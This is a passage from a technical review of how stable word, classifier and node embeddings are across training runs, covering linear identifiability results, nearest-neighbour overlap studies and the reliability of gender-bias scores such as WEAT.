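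Another of their experiments suggests that training may favour solutions with useful cosines over others in the solution set. They applied 1,000 random maps to downloaded GloVe vectors and compared the resulting cosines with human similarity ratings. The scores varied widely, and the original vectors scored near the top of the range. However, some of the random maps shrank whole dimensions to almost nothing, so it was easy for the original vectors to score relatively well.

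The free dimensions thus limit what could change without affecting the objective, but they don't predict how much neighbour lists will change. Measuring that requires retraining. Retrained vectors may also differ in ways that no invertible map describes, since real runs don't reach exactly the same word-context products.

### Language models and classifiers

Language models and classifiers have a similar structure in their last step. The network turns an input x, such as the text so far, into an embedding f(x). Each possible output y, such as a next token or a class label, has its own vector g(y), and the model computes

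p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. An invertible map on the embeddings, with the matching inverse on the output vectors, again leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a converse. If two models with M-dimensional embeddings give the same probabilities for all inputs and outputs, and a diversity condition holds, then an invertible matrix A relates their embeddings:

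f(x) = A f′(x) for every input x

This is the linear identifiability theorem. The proof begins with the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, y₁ and y₂. Taking its logarithm removes the sum in the denominator and leaves

log [p(y₁ | x) / p(y₂ | x)] = (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x)

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. Each pair of outputs gives one linear equation that relates f(x) to f′(x). If M pairs have difference vectors that are linearly independent in both models, the equations determine f(x) from f′(x) through a matrix that is the same for every input.

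The diversity condition guarantees enough independent equations. It requires both the embeddings and the differences between output vectors to span all M dimensions, which takes at least M + 1 possible outputs. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, far above the minimum of 769. A classifier with 10 classes and 64-dimensional embeddings cannot satisfy the condition.

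Roeder and colleagues tested the theorem where its assumptions hold by training two small networks with two-dimensional embeddings on an artificial problem with 18 classes. After about 4,000 training steps, a linear map closely aligned the two sets of embeddings. The theorem covers only the layer just before the output. In a comparison of four published GPT-2 models, that layer matched more closely across the models than three earlier layers did.

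*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) proves that without diversity, equal probabilities fix only the parts of the embeddings that affect the outputs, up to an invertible linear map. For instance, if all output vectors have the same third coordinate, the third coordinate of f(x) adds the same amount to every output's score and cancels out of the probabilities. Two models could then have unrelated values in that coordinate, and no linear map would turn one model's values into the other's. The theorem also covers models with different numbers of dimensions.

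Researchers find some properties of embeddings by fitting a linear classifier, or probe. For example, a probe might predict from a text's embedding how likely the model is to answer "yes" when the question "Is the text written in English?" follows the text. Marconato and colleagues show that, under conditions that diversity guarantees, a probe can do this either for all models with the same output probabilities or for none of them. Parallel differences, such as those between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" and for "lucky" and "luckiest", are guaranteed to stay parallel across these models only within the parts of the vectors that affect the outputs.

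Yet researchers often see such parallels in plots of whole embeddings, where large arbitrary components would hide them. Marconato and colleagues infer that these components are small in the models studied. Either the models satisfy diversity, or something about their training or architecture favours particular solutions. The balance argument raises the second possibility for word vectors too.

The theorem implies that linear separability is more reliable than cosine similarity. If a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent separates two groups of embeddings, applying the same invertible linear map to it and to the embeddings preserves the separation but can change the cosines. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted invertible maps into two small trained image classifiers and adjusted the last layer to compensate, which left every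 prediction unchanged.

Cain applied maps to the embeddings of two image classifiers without changing their predictions. The cosines between embeddings changed by 0.13 on average in a classifier of handwritten digits, and by 0.05 in one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In both networks, the lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had an overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in both lists. That corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten. With a stronger map, whose largest stretch was 20 times its smallest, the nearest neighbour changed for about 37% of the CIFAR-10 images. Cain chose these maps by hand, so the figures show how far neighbours can move while predictions stay the same, and retraining may move them less or more.

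### Nearly equal probabilities can hide different geometry

Two real training runs never produce exactly the same probabilities, so the linear identifiability theorem never strictly applies to them. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' probabilities does not guarantee that their embeddings are nearly linearly related. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, weighting each output by its probability under the first model.

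In their construction, the first model's output vectors point in different directions and all have length ρ, and the embeddings for each class cluster near that class's output vector. The second model permutes the positions of the output vectors and moves each cluster along with its vector. Each embedding keeps its angle to the correct output vector, but the neighbouring classes change. With a suitable permutation, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. As ρ increases, both models become almost certain of the same labels, so the divergence between them approaches zero, while the embeddings stay fixed.

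Suppose five classes are evenly spaced around a circle. Going around it, the first model has the order cat, dog, horse, ship, truck, and the second has cat, horse, truck, dog, ship. Take an image whose embedding has length 1 and points exactly along the vector for "cat":

| | ρ = 3 | ρ = 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "cat", both models | 79% | over 99.999% |
| Probability of "dog", first model | 10% | 0.0004% |
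| Probability of "dog", second model | 0.3% | below 0.000000000001% |

At ρ = 18 the two models make almost the same predictions, but a straight line can separate the animals from the vehicles in the first model and not in the second, where the two groups are interleaved. Even linear separability, which every invertible linear map preserves, can therefore differ between such models.

When two models assign exactly equal probabilities, the linear identifiability theorem guarantees that a linear map relates their embeddings. Its proof uses the ratios between the probabilities of all outputs, however improbable they are. At ρ = 18, the logarithm of the ratio of "dog" to "cat" is about −12.4 in the first model and −32.6 in the second. The KL divergence gives this difference almost no weight because both models assign "dog" such a low probability. Ordinary classification training also gives such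 differences little weight. Nielsen and colleagues also prove that, when each training input has one correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss with embeddings that no linear map relates. Language models may be able to differ in a similar way, since often only a few tokens are plausible continuations of a text.

Another proposed distance, based on log probabilities, does detect such differences. For each label, it takes the log probabilities that a model assigns across inputs and divides them by the spread of the log ratio between that label and a reference label. It then measures how much the difference between the two models' scaled values varies across inputs, and keeps the largest result over the labels. A matching calculation across labels covers the output vectors. Two further terms with a tiny weight ensure that the distance is zero only for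 identical distributions.

If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the models' embeddings, adjusted for linear maps, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of embedding dimensions. Since the measure cannot exceed 1, this bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and about 0.00065 for 768, which is a demanding requirement for large models.

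In a numerical version of the construction, increasing ρ from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the new distance stayed at about 1.32. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of embeddings and 0 when they have no linear relation, never exceeded 0.001.

Trained networks show a milder form of the same rearrangement. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds and two-dimensional embeddings. "Cat" and "dog" were neighbours in all ten, as were "automobile" and "truck". "Airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in only five, and in four of the other five "frog" lay between them. "Truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one network and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. These two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

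However, the two networks' probabilities were not close. Their KL divergence was about 1.1, and their distance on the new measure was about 1.55, too large for the guarantee to apply. The experiment shows that networks with similar accuracy can arrange classes differently, but it does not reproduce the theorem's case of nearly equal probabilities. With only two dimensions, the ten classes also have to form a ring, where each can have only two neighbours. With hundreds of dimensions, a class could lie close to all the classes it resembles, and Nielsen and colleagues found closer agreement between wider networks on artificial data.

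They suggest that the stable neighbours are classes whose images look so alike that separating them would hurt performance, while the other classes can go in several equally good places. If the same is true of words, a researcher should put more trust in a close neighbour that the training task requires than in one further down the list.

### What each transformation preserves

The table applies when the matching inverse map is applied to the output or context vectors, as in the examples. Its last column refers to Nielsen and colleagues' rearrangement of clusters, with long output vectors.

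| Quantity | Rotation or reflection | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Rearranged clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | Change | Change | Change | Change |
| Cosines | Preserved | Preserved | Can change | Can change |
| Neighbour lists, by cosine | Preserved | Preserved | Can change | Can change |
| Linear separability of two groups | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Can change |
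| Output probabilities | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved | Nearly preserved |

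## How much nearest-neighbour lists change

Between 2016 and 2021, several research groups trained static embeddings repeatedly and counted how many of each word's nearest neighbours reappeared. Language models have since replaced these embeddings in most applications, but the figures still apply fairly directly to research that uses word2vec and GloVe on small collections of text.

### Overlap between two lists

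Neighbour overlap is the share of a word's k nearest neighbours that two embedding spaces have in common. If m words appear in both lists, the overlap is m/k. Some studies instead report Jaccard similarity, which divides m by the number of distinct words across both lists, 2k − m. Neither measure depends on the order of the words in the lists, and rotating either space leaves both measures unchanged.

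Rettenmeier (2020), in *Word Embeddings*, gives an example from two runs of word2vec on the English Wikipedia. The table shows the ten words nearest to "momentum" in the first run, followed by "velocity", which came fifteenth.

| Rank, run 1 | Rank, run 2 | Word | Cosine, run 1 | Cosine, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | inertia | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| 2 | 3 | kinetic | 0.630 | 0.613 |
| 3 | 2 | momenta | 0.626 | 0.615 |
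| 4 | 6 | energy | 0.593 | 0.590 |
| 5 | 5 | centripetal | 0.586 | 0.592 |
| 6 | 9 | mass-energy | 0.581 | 0.575 |
| 7 | 4 | vorticity | 0.578 | 0.593 |
| 8 | 7 | gravitational | 0.577 | 0.587 |
| 9 | 11 | angular | 0.576 | 0.570 |
| 10 | 16 | relativistic | 0.572 | 0.564 |
| 15 | 8 | velocity | 0.564 | 0.582 |

"Angular" and "relativistic" leave the top ten in the second run, and "velocity" and one other word replace them. Eight words remain, so the neighbour overlap is 8/10 = 0.8 and the Jaccard similarity is 8/12 = 0.67. For the top fifteen, the overlap is 11/15 = 0.73 and the Jaccard similarity is 11/19 = 0.58. Because an overlap of p corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of p/(2 − p), the two measures carry the same information about a pair of lists, but a reader who confuses them will misjudge how much the lists changed.

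### Why near-ties make lists fragile

In the first run, the ten words in sixth to fifteenth place have cosines between 0.564 and 0.581, so tiny changes can reorder them. "Relativistic" fell six places because its cosine dropped by 0.008.

Rettenmeier trained 32 such models to see how large these changes usually are. The cosine between "momentum" and a given neighbour typically had a standard deviation of about 0.01 across the models. The gaps between neighbours are larger than that at the top of the list, where the average cosine is 0.650 for "inertia" and 0.633 for "momenta". But the average cosine falls by only about 0.003 per place from fifth to tenth, and by about 0.001 per place from tenth to fiftieth. Many words therefore have nearly the same average cosine as a word near the end of a top-ten list.

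Rettenmeier turned this reasoning into a formula by assuming that each cosine follows a normal distribution across runs and varies independently of the others, which fitted most of the data well. For "momentum", the formula gives "inertia" an 86.7% chance of being the nearest neighbour in a given run, "momenta" 12.4% and "kinetic" 0.9%. The chance that two runs have the same nearest neighbour is the sum of the squares of these probabilities, or about 77%.

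Rettenmeier also applied the formula with the same standard deviation for every pair of words, so that only the gaps between average cosines could make a difference. The predicted overlap for the single nearest neighbour still correlated with the observed overlap at 0.968 or higher in seven languages and with three algorithms. Whether a word keeps its nearest neighbour therefore depends almost entirely on how close the candidates' average cosines are, and hardly at all on whether that word's cosines fluctuate more than those of other words.

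Rettenmeier concludes that neighbour overlap is a poor measure of how far a word's vector moves, and recommends measuring changes in its cosines with the whole vocabulary. This criticism is fair if the study is about the vectors themselves. But someone who publishes a list of ten neighbours wants to know whether those words would reappear after retraining, and overlap measures that directly.

Stability also depends on the length of the list, so a word whose closest neighbour is dependable can still have an unreliable top fifty. Rettenmeier ranked 1,000 words by overlap, using lists of two neighbours and then lists of fifty. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65 in word2vec, 0.42 in GloVe and only 0.29 in fastText, a relative of word2vec that builds each word's vector from vectors for the letter sequences in it.

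### Six small corpora

Antoniak and Mimno chose six corpora of the kind that social scientists study. Two contain opinions from the 4th and 9th Circuit federal appeals courts (5,368 and 9,729 documents, averaging more than 2,000 words). Two contain *New York Times* articles from 2000 on sports and music (8,786 and 3,666 documents of about 700 words). The last two contain posts from the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians (331,635 and 63,578 documents, averaging 44 and 66 words). Each corpus has between about 2.6 million and 20.5 million words, far fewer than the billions used to train most downloadable vectors.

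They removed duplicate documents and words that occurred fewer than 20 times, then trained 100-dimensional vectors with LSA, skip-gram, GloVe and PPMI with SVD. For each combination, they ran each of the fixed, shuffled and bootstrap settings described earlier 50 times. They also repeated the experiments on the first 20% of each corpus, and with single sentences shuffled or resampled instead of whole documents.

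Over the 50 runs, a query word's cosines with other words varied most for PPMI in every setting. They varied least for GloVe and LSA when every run received the same documents, whatever their order. Resampling the documents increased the variation for all four algorithms, though less for PPMI, and smaller corpora and longer documents increased it further. Resampling a long document adds or removes hundreds of related word pairs at once, whereas resampling single sentences spreads the changes more evenly.

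These changes reach the neighbour lists. Here are the words nearest to "pregnancy" in three bootstrap runs of skip-gram on the 9th Circuit opinions:

- Run 1: viability, pregnancies, abortion, abortions, fetus, gestation, surgery, expiration, sudden, fetal
- Run 5: trimester, surgery, incarceration, visit, arrival, pain, headaches, birthday, neck, tenure
- Run 7: abdomen, tenure, stepfather, wife, groin, throat, grandmother, daughter, panic, jaw

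Antoniak and Mimno print seven nearest-neighbour lists for "pregnancy", and no word appears in all of them. Two lists overlap by 23% on average, and three of the 21 pairs have no word in common. As they point out, the first list suggests that the judges associate pregnancy with abortion and viability, and the fifth suggests prisons and family visits. The seventh suggests relatives and injuries.

That example was a bad case, and the neighbours of "evolution" were more stable across seven GloVe runs on AskScience. "Selection" was always the nearest neighbour, and the average overlap between lists was 76%. However, "human" and "humans" ranked second and third in one run, and neither was in the top ten in another. The two examples differ in algorithm, corpus and document length, so they do not show which of these made "evolution" more stable.

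Rettenmeier later used the same three settings on much larger corpora, the Wikipedias of seven languages. The next table gives how much a cosine similarity typically changes (root-mean-square) from one run to another on the Polish Wikipedia (469 million tokens).

| Algorithm | Fixed | Shuffled | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (skip-gram) | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| GloVe | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
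| fastText | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.049 |

Document order doesn't affect GloVe, which counts word co-occurrences before fitting vectors, but it more than doubles the change in word2vec's nearest-neighbour lists. Resampling the documents causes the largest changes in all three, so a researcher who only retrains on the same corpus will underestimate how much the vectors depend on which texts it contains. Antoniak and Mimno therefore recommend averaging cosines over many bootstrap samples.

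### How much overlap other studies found

In one example, Wendlandt and colleagues trained word2vec three times on the arts section of the *New York Times*, about 690,000 words, changing only the random seed, and compared the nearest neighbours of "international". The first list included "egyptian", "folk" and "chairwoman", the second "bard", "chicago" and "whitney", and the third "glimmerglass", "institute" and "jazz". Only "metropolitan" and "national" appeared in all three, and the average overlap was 40%. The word is not especially rare, as it occurs 106 times in that section.

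In their main study, they asked what makes some words more stable than others. They used 2,521 words that occur in all of seven text collections: five sections of the newspaper, the five combined, and the English proceedings of the European Parliament. They trained word2vec, GloVe and PPMI vectors with 50 to 800 dimensions, measured how much each word's nearest-neighbour lists overlapped between pairs of spaces, and fitted a linear regression to nearly 28 million comparisons. Numerals had the highest average overlap, at 47%. Verbs, adjectives and nouns averaged 30 or 31%, prepositions 25% and punctuation marks 22%. Many comparisons were between spaces with different texts or algorithms, so these averages probably understate the overlap when the same model is retrained on the same text.

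The regression used properties of the word, the texts and the algorithms, and explained about 30% of the variance in overlap. Part of speech and whether the two spaces came from the same kind of text were among the strongest predictors. How early a word first appears in the training data also had large weights, but leaving it out lowered the explained variance only from 30.1% to 29.1%.

Pierrejean and Tanguy, in *Investigating the Stability of Concrete Nouns in Word Embeddings*, found higher overlap. They trained skip-gram five times on each of four corpora and compared lists of 25 neighbours for words that occur more than 100 times. On average, between 16% and 22% of the neighbours changed between runs. In the British National Corpus, concrete nouns such as "kitchen" and "grandmother" kept their neighbours slightly more often than abstract ones such as "legacy". In a corpus of computational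 linguistics papers, abstract nouns kept their neighbours more often, because words like "carrot" and "turtle" occur there only in example sentences, while "recall" and "precision" are technical terms.

In 2018, they had tried to use simple features of a word, including its frequency, number of meanings and vector length, to predict how much its neighbours would vary. The two most useful features were the word's part of speech and its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour. The usefulness of cosine similarity fits Rettenmeier's analysis if a high value usually means that the nearest neighbour is much closer to the word than the other candidates are.

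Two other studies found very different overlaps. Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021), in *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, compared five runs of each algorithm on four corpora of about 50 million tokens. The overlap was around 90% for fastText but below 60% for GloVe and word2vec, even after 30 passes through the data. Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020), in *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, trained GloVe on five separate samples of 100,000 sentences from each language's Wikipedia. The average overlap ranged from 0.58% in Korean to 2.46% in Vietnamese. Even at 2.46%, two lists of ten words share only about a quarter of a word on average.

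| Study | Training text | What differed | List length | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antoniak and Mimno, "pregnancy" | 20 million words | Documents | 10 | 23% |
| Wendlandt and colleagues, "international" | 0.7 million words | Seed | 10 | 40% |
| Pierrejean and Tanguy | 100 million to 3 billion words | Seed | 25 | 78–84% |
| Borah and colleagues | 50 million tokens | Seed | 10 | About 90% (fastText), below 60% (others) |
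| Burdick and colleagues | 100,000 sentences | Sentences | 10 | 0.6–2.5% |

No single percentage can summarise these results. Burdick and colleagues averaded over every word that occurred at least five times in a small sample, and their samples had no sentences in common. Most words in such a sample are rare, so the model has only a few contexts from which to learn them. Overlap was much higher for "rock", a familiar word, in larger samples. It averaged 67% across three GloVe models trained on different subsets of the English Wikipedia, and the neighbours that changed included "sedimentary" and "climbing", which relate to different senses of "rock" than "punk" and "indie" do. Pierrejean and Tanguy left out words with 100 occurrences or fewer, which probably explains part of the difference between their results and those of Borah and colleagues for word2vec.

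The high overlap for fastText seems to conflict with Rettenmeier's table, in which fastText's cosines changed more than those of the other algorithms when the documents were shuffled. Because fastText uses letter sequences, it gives words like "walk", "walked" and "walking" similar vectors, and such words may lead the list by enough to stay on it despite the larger fluctuations. Borah and colleagues also found that fastText's overlap fell slightly as the lists grew longer, while the overlap for the other algorithms rose. Neither study tested this explanation, and they used different training settings.

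Burdick and colleagues related overlap to grammar in 37 languages, using samples of Wikipedia and translations of the Bible. Languages with many prefixes and suffixes tended to have lower overlap, and those without grammatical gender had higher overlap. Both patterns make sense, since extra word forms divide the same amount of text among more vectors. The regression explained 96% of the variance, but it had far more grammatical features than languages, so a close fit was almost guaranteed. For languages left out of the fitting, its predictions had an average error of 0.62 percentage points, compared with 0.86 for guessing the mean (p = 0.06).

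### Does word frequency matter?

A researcher might hope that sticking to common words is enough to get stable lists. Studies disagree about this.

| Study | Words compared | What differed | Reported effect of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellrich and Hahn's *Bad Company* (2016) | English and German words from books | Seed | Medium-frequency words are least stable |
| Wendlandt and colleagues | 2,521 words found in all seven collections | Seed, text, algorithm, dimension | Almost none |
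| Pierrejean and Tanguy | Words with over 100 occurrences | Seed | The rarest and commonest words are least stable |
| Borah and colleagues | Words with at least 5 occurrences | Seed | Overlap rises with frequency, with a wide spread at every level |
| Rettenmeier | Words with at least 5 occurrences | Seed and document order, or documents | None for the seed and order, but rare words are more sensitive to the documents (except in fastText) |

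Wendlandt and colleagues base their conclusion on their regression, in which frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variance and removing it from the full model made no difference. But their data mixed repeats of one procedure with comparisons between newspapers and parliamentary debates, or between GloVe and word2vec. Differences in corpus and algorithm have large effects on overlap, so even a real effect of frequency would explain only a small share of the total variance. They also included only words that occurred in all seven collections, which excluded most rare and specialised words. And a linear regression cannot detect a pattern in which overlap peaks or dips at medium frequencies. When they plotted word2vec's overlap on a single corpus, it did rise with frequency, although it varied enormously among medium-frequency words.

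Rettenmeier's results suggest that whether rare words vary more than common ones depends on what changes between training runs. If a word occurs ten times, in eight documents, every run on the full corpus uses all ten occurrences, so a new seed need not affect it more than a common word. A bootstrap sample might contain only four of them, and the vector would then reflect a different set of contexts. For word2vec and GloVe, Rettenmeier found that the variation due to resampling fell as frequency rose, while the variation between runs on shuffled documents stayed almost flat. With fastText, neither changed much with frequency, perhaps because a rare word shares its letter sequences with common ones.

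The choice of measure probably matters as well. Rettenmeier measured changes in cosines, whereas the other studies counted neighbours, and a common word may have many near-tied neighbours even if its cosines barely move. This could explain why Pierrejean and Tanguy found unstable lists among the most frequent words. Overall, though, their correlations between frequency and variation were negative in all four corpora, from −0.15 to −0.42, which means that frequent words varied less. (One sentence in their paper states the opposite, but the rare and unstable "carrot" and "turtle" agree with the numbers.)

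When a corpus is small and its documents were chosen partly by accident, a word's frequency is therefore a reasonable warning sign of unstable neighbours. But frequency is a poor guide to any individual word, because every frequency group contains both stable and unstable words. A researcher interested in a particular word has to retrain the model and check whether that word's neighbours change.

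### Are factorised count tables the most stable method or the least?

In *Don't Get Fooled by Word Embeddings*, Hellrich and Hahn (2017) argue for PPMI with SVD because it makes no random choices that could change the neighbours between runs. They trained three models with each of three methods on 645 German texts from the 19th century and compared the neighbours of the 1,000 most frequent nouns. The three PPMI models agreed perfectly. The GloVe models did not, and the skip-gram models agreed much less. Two skip-gram models put words such as "schmerzen" (pain) closest to "Herz" (heart), while the third put "herzen" (to caress) there.

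Antoniak and Mimno ranked PPMI as the most variable of their four algorithms. The two studies' results differ because they tested different procedures under the same name. In Antoniak and Mimno's study, the variation arose before the factorisation, when the software discarded different occurrences of frequent words in each run.

A word that makes up 0.01% of a corpus of 20 million words occurs about 2,000 times. With their threshold of 0.00001, the formula given earlier has the software drop 68% of those occurrences, so each run counts a different set of about 630. Because each run already used a different sample of the text, this would also explain why resampling the documents added less variation for PPMI than for the other methods.

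Hellrich and Hahn do not state whether their software discarded words at random. The perfect agreement was genuine if the software kept every word or discarded words deterministically, but an artefact if it discarded them at random with a fixed seed. The dispute is therefore about preprocessing, and anyone who chooses PPMI for its stability should first check whether and how their software discards words.

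Wendlandt and colleagues considered PPMI deterministic and trained it only once per setting. Within a single text collection, the overlap between its nearest-neighbour lists was still well below 100% and similar to GloVe's. The differences presumably came from the number of dimensions rather than from retraining with the same settings.

Hellrich and Hahn also trained all three models on the same texts, so their test could not show whether a different selection of 19th-century books would have given "Herz" different nearest neighbours.

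### Do larger corpora solve the problem?

The vectors that people download were usually trained on far more text than most of these experiments used. Antoniak and Mimno found less variation in their full corpora than in the 20% subsets, but more text does not eliminate it. In Pierrejean and Tanguy's study, the largest corpus, 3 billion words of web pages, had the most turnover, with 22% of neighbours changing between runs, compared with 17% in the 100-million-word British National Corpus.

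Rettenmeier's corpora vary even more in size. The English Wikipedia, at 4.5 billion tokens, is almost a hundred times the size of the Hindi one. With word2vec, the typical change in a cosine between runs was 0.031 for English and 0.036 for Hindi on shuffled documents, and 0.058 and 0.068 on bootstrap samples.

Larger corpora also contain more distinct words, which confounds these comparisons. The web collection had nearly seven times as many words above the 100-occurrence threshold as the British National Corpus, so there were more candidates for each place on a list. The Hindi and English Wikipedias differ in language as well as size. A fairer test would follow the same words as a single corpus grows. Even so, the results give no reason to assume that training on billions of words eliminates run-to-run variation in downloaded embeddings. They also don't justify applying the very low overlaps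 from samples of 100,000 sentences to common words in those embeddings.

### Effects on later tasks

Wendlandt and colleagues tested whether unstable vectors cause errors in labelling words by part of speech. They trained nine sets of word2vec vectors with different seeds and gave each set to a small neural network. The network reached 95.5% accuracy when it could adjust the vectors during its own training. With fixed vectors, accuracy was 85.0% and errors were more clearly related to neighbour overlap. Training moved the vectors of unstable words further than those of stable ones. The researchers conclude that this training appears to compensate for instability.

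That remedy is unavailable when several systems share one set of fixed vectors. Leszczynski and colleagues studied this situation by comparing the predictions of pairs of systems that used vectors from slightly different corpora. On a task that classifies sentences as positive or negative, adding 1% more text to the corpus could change 15% of the predictions.

Neighbour overlap between two embedding spaces predicted how often the systems trained on them would disagree. It did this about as well as a measure that Leszczynski and colleagues had derived mathematically for the purpose, and better than most of the alternatives. A developer could therefore use it to compare settings without training every system. The result also suggests that changes in neighbour lists reflect differences that affect other systems, at least for the 10,000 most frequent words, the only ones in the calculation.

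Giving each vector more memory, measured as the number of dimensions multiplied by the bits per coordinate, reduced the disagreement. Each doubling lowered the share of changed predictions by about 1.3 percentage points, a relative reduction of 5% to 37%. The benefit levelled off at around 1,000 bits per word, enough for 250 dimensions at 4 bits each. Using more than 4 bits per coordinate made little difference.

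### More dimensions are not always more stable

Similarly, Borah and colleagues found that the overlap in neighbour lists between runs rose with the number of dimensions and levelled off at about 300, the setting they recommend. Evidence from networks suggests that whether this advice holds depends on the algorithm.

A node embedding assigns a vector to each node of a network, such as a person in a social network or a paper in a citation network. In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) trained more than 150,000 sets of these vectors, using five methods and between 4 and 4,096 dimensions. They aimed for 30 runs on the same data for each combination of method, number of dimensions and real network.

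As the dimension increased, node2vec and ASNE generally became more stable, while GraphSAGE and VERSE often became less stable, or improved over part of the range and then got worse. Both node2vec and ASNE are closely related to word2vec. The node2vec method applies word2vec's skip-gram objective to random walks through the network, treating each walk like a sentence, and the version of ASNE in the study runs on Doc2Vec, which extends word2vec to documents. The benefit of extra dimensions may therefore be specific to this family of algorithms.

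The researchers tuned each method's other settings at 128 dimensions and reused them at every size, so some of the instability at very small or large sizes could come from unsuitable settings. They also found that the most stable dimension did not necessarily give the best predictions. Choosing the dimension by accuracy alone may therefore produce vectors that change more than necessary, while reproducible neighbours may come from a worse model if stability is the only criterion.

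## How much bias scores change

A bias score uses the same cosines as a neighbour list but combines them into one number, often after averaging over many words. It could therefore change less between runs than the lists do. Whether it does depends on the formula, the words the researcher chooses, and whether the claim is about one word or a group.

### Scores for a single word

The simplest score needs a target word, such as a profession, and a gender pair, such as "he" and "she". If w, m and f are the vectors of the target word, the male word and the female word, the score is the difference of cosines:

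cos(w, m) − cos(w, f)

A positive value means that the target word lies closer to the male word. Researchers often average the score over several gender pairs.

RIPA (relational inner product association) instead projects w onto a gender direction, which runs from the female word to the male one:

w · (m − f) / |m − f|

The vectors keep their original lengths here. If every vector had length 1, the dot product w · (m − f) would be exactly the difference of cosines, as Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, point out. With unequal lengths the two scores can disagree. Suppose an invented space gives "pilot" the vector (5, 0), "he" (3, 4) and "she" (5, 12):

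- Difference of cosines: 15/25 − 25/65 = 0.600 − 0.385 = 0.215
- RIPA: (5, 0) · (−2, −8) / √68 = −10/8.25 = −1.21

"Pilot" leans male on the difference of cosines and female on RIPA, because the vector for "she" is 2.6 times as long as the vector for "he". Real vectors also differ in length. Du and colleagues cite a finding that rarer words tend to have longer vectors, and "she" is rarer than "he" in many corpora.

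The neighbour-based score starts from a word's k nearest neighbours, usually 100. The researcher labels each neighbour male or female by its own difference of cosines and computes

(male neighbours − female neighbours) / k

If 58 neighbours lean male and 42 lean female, the score is 0.16. A neighbour that barely leans either way counts as much as one that leans strongly.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

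Many claims concern groups of words, for example that science is more male than the arts. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) for such claims, modelled on a psychological test of people's implicit biases. It takes two lists of target words, X and Y (say, science and arts words), and two lists of attribute words, A and B (say, male and female words). Each target word w gets an association score:

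s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two target lists:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

It cannot exceed 2 in either direction. Here are invented association scores from two runs on the same text:

| Word | List | s, run 1 | s, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| physics | science | 0.10 | 0.06 |
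| chemistry | science | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| astronomy | science | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| poetry | arts | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| dance | arts | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| sculpture | arts | −0.08 | −0.08 |

In run 1 the means are 0.06 and −0.04, the standard deviation is 0.065, and d = 0.10/0.065 = 1.53. In run 2 the means are 0.013 and −0.013, the standard deviation is 0.052, and d = 0.51. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale, so association scores a tenth as large would give the same effect sizes, and a large d need not mean a large difference in cosines. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, an error that averaging over runs would not remove.

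### What the permutation test leaves out

WEAT comes with a significance test. The researcher pools the target words, splits them into two equal lists in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a larger difference than the real one:

p = Pr[S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ) > S(X, Y)], where S is the sum of s over the first list minus the sum over the second

*The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) describes the purpose of the permutation test as making sure that random splits of the target words do not also produce large effect sizes. Six target words can be split into two equal groups in 20 ways. In run 1, none of these gives a larger effect size than the real split, so p = 0. In run 2, five do, so p = 0.25.

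The first run's result gives no indication of the second's, because the test reshuffles words but keeps the vectors fixed. The test does allow for some noise. If retraining moved each target word independently, the movements would add to the spread between words, making large differences more common among random splits. But every association score uses the same attribute vectors. If the vector for "she" moves towards the science words, their scores all fall together, as they did in run 2, and reshuffling words within one run can't show how often that happens.

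Longer lists don't solve this. With eight words in each list there are 12,870 splits, and p can be very small even for a difference that appears in only one training run. To find out whether the difference would reappear, the researcher has to train the model again.

### 32 runs with different random seeds

Du and colleagues trained 32 skip-gram and 32 GloVe models with 300 dimensions on each of three corpora, changing only the random seed. Two corpora were posts and replies from 2014 in the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians (158 million and 137 million tokens, by their count). The third was WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used 23 gender pairs to compute the three single-word scores for 320 occupations, a second list of 76 occupations, 230 adjectives, the 10,000 most frequent words in a very large web corpus, and each corpus's full vocabulary.

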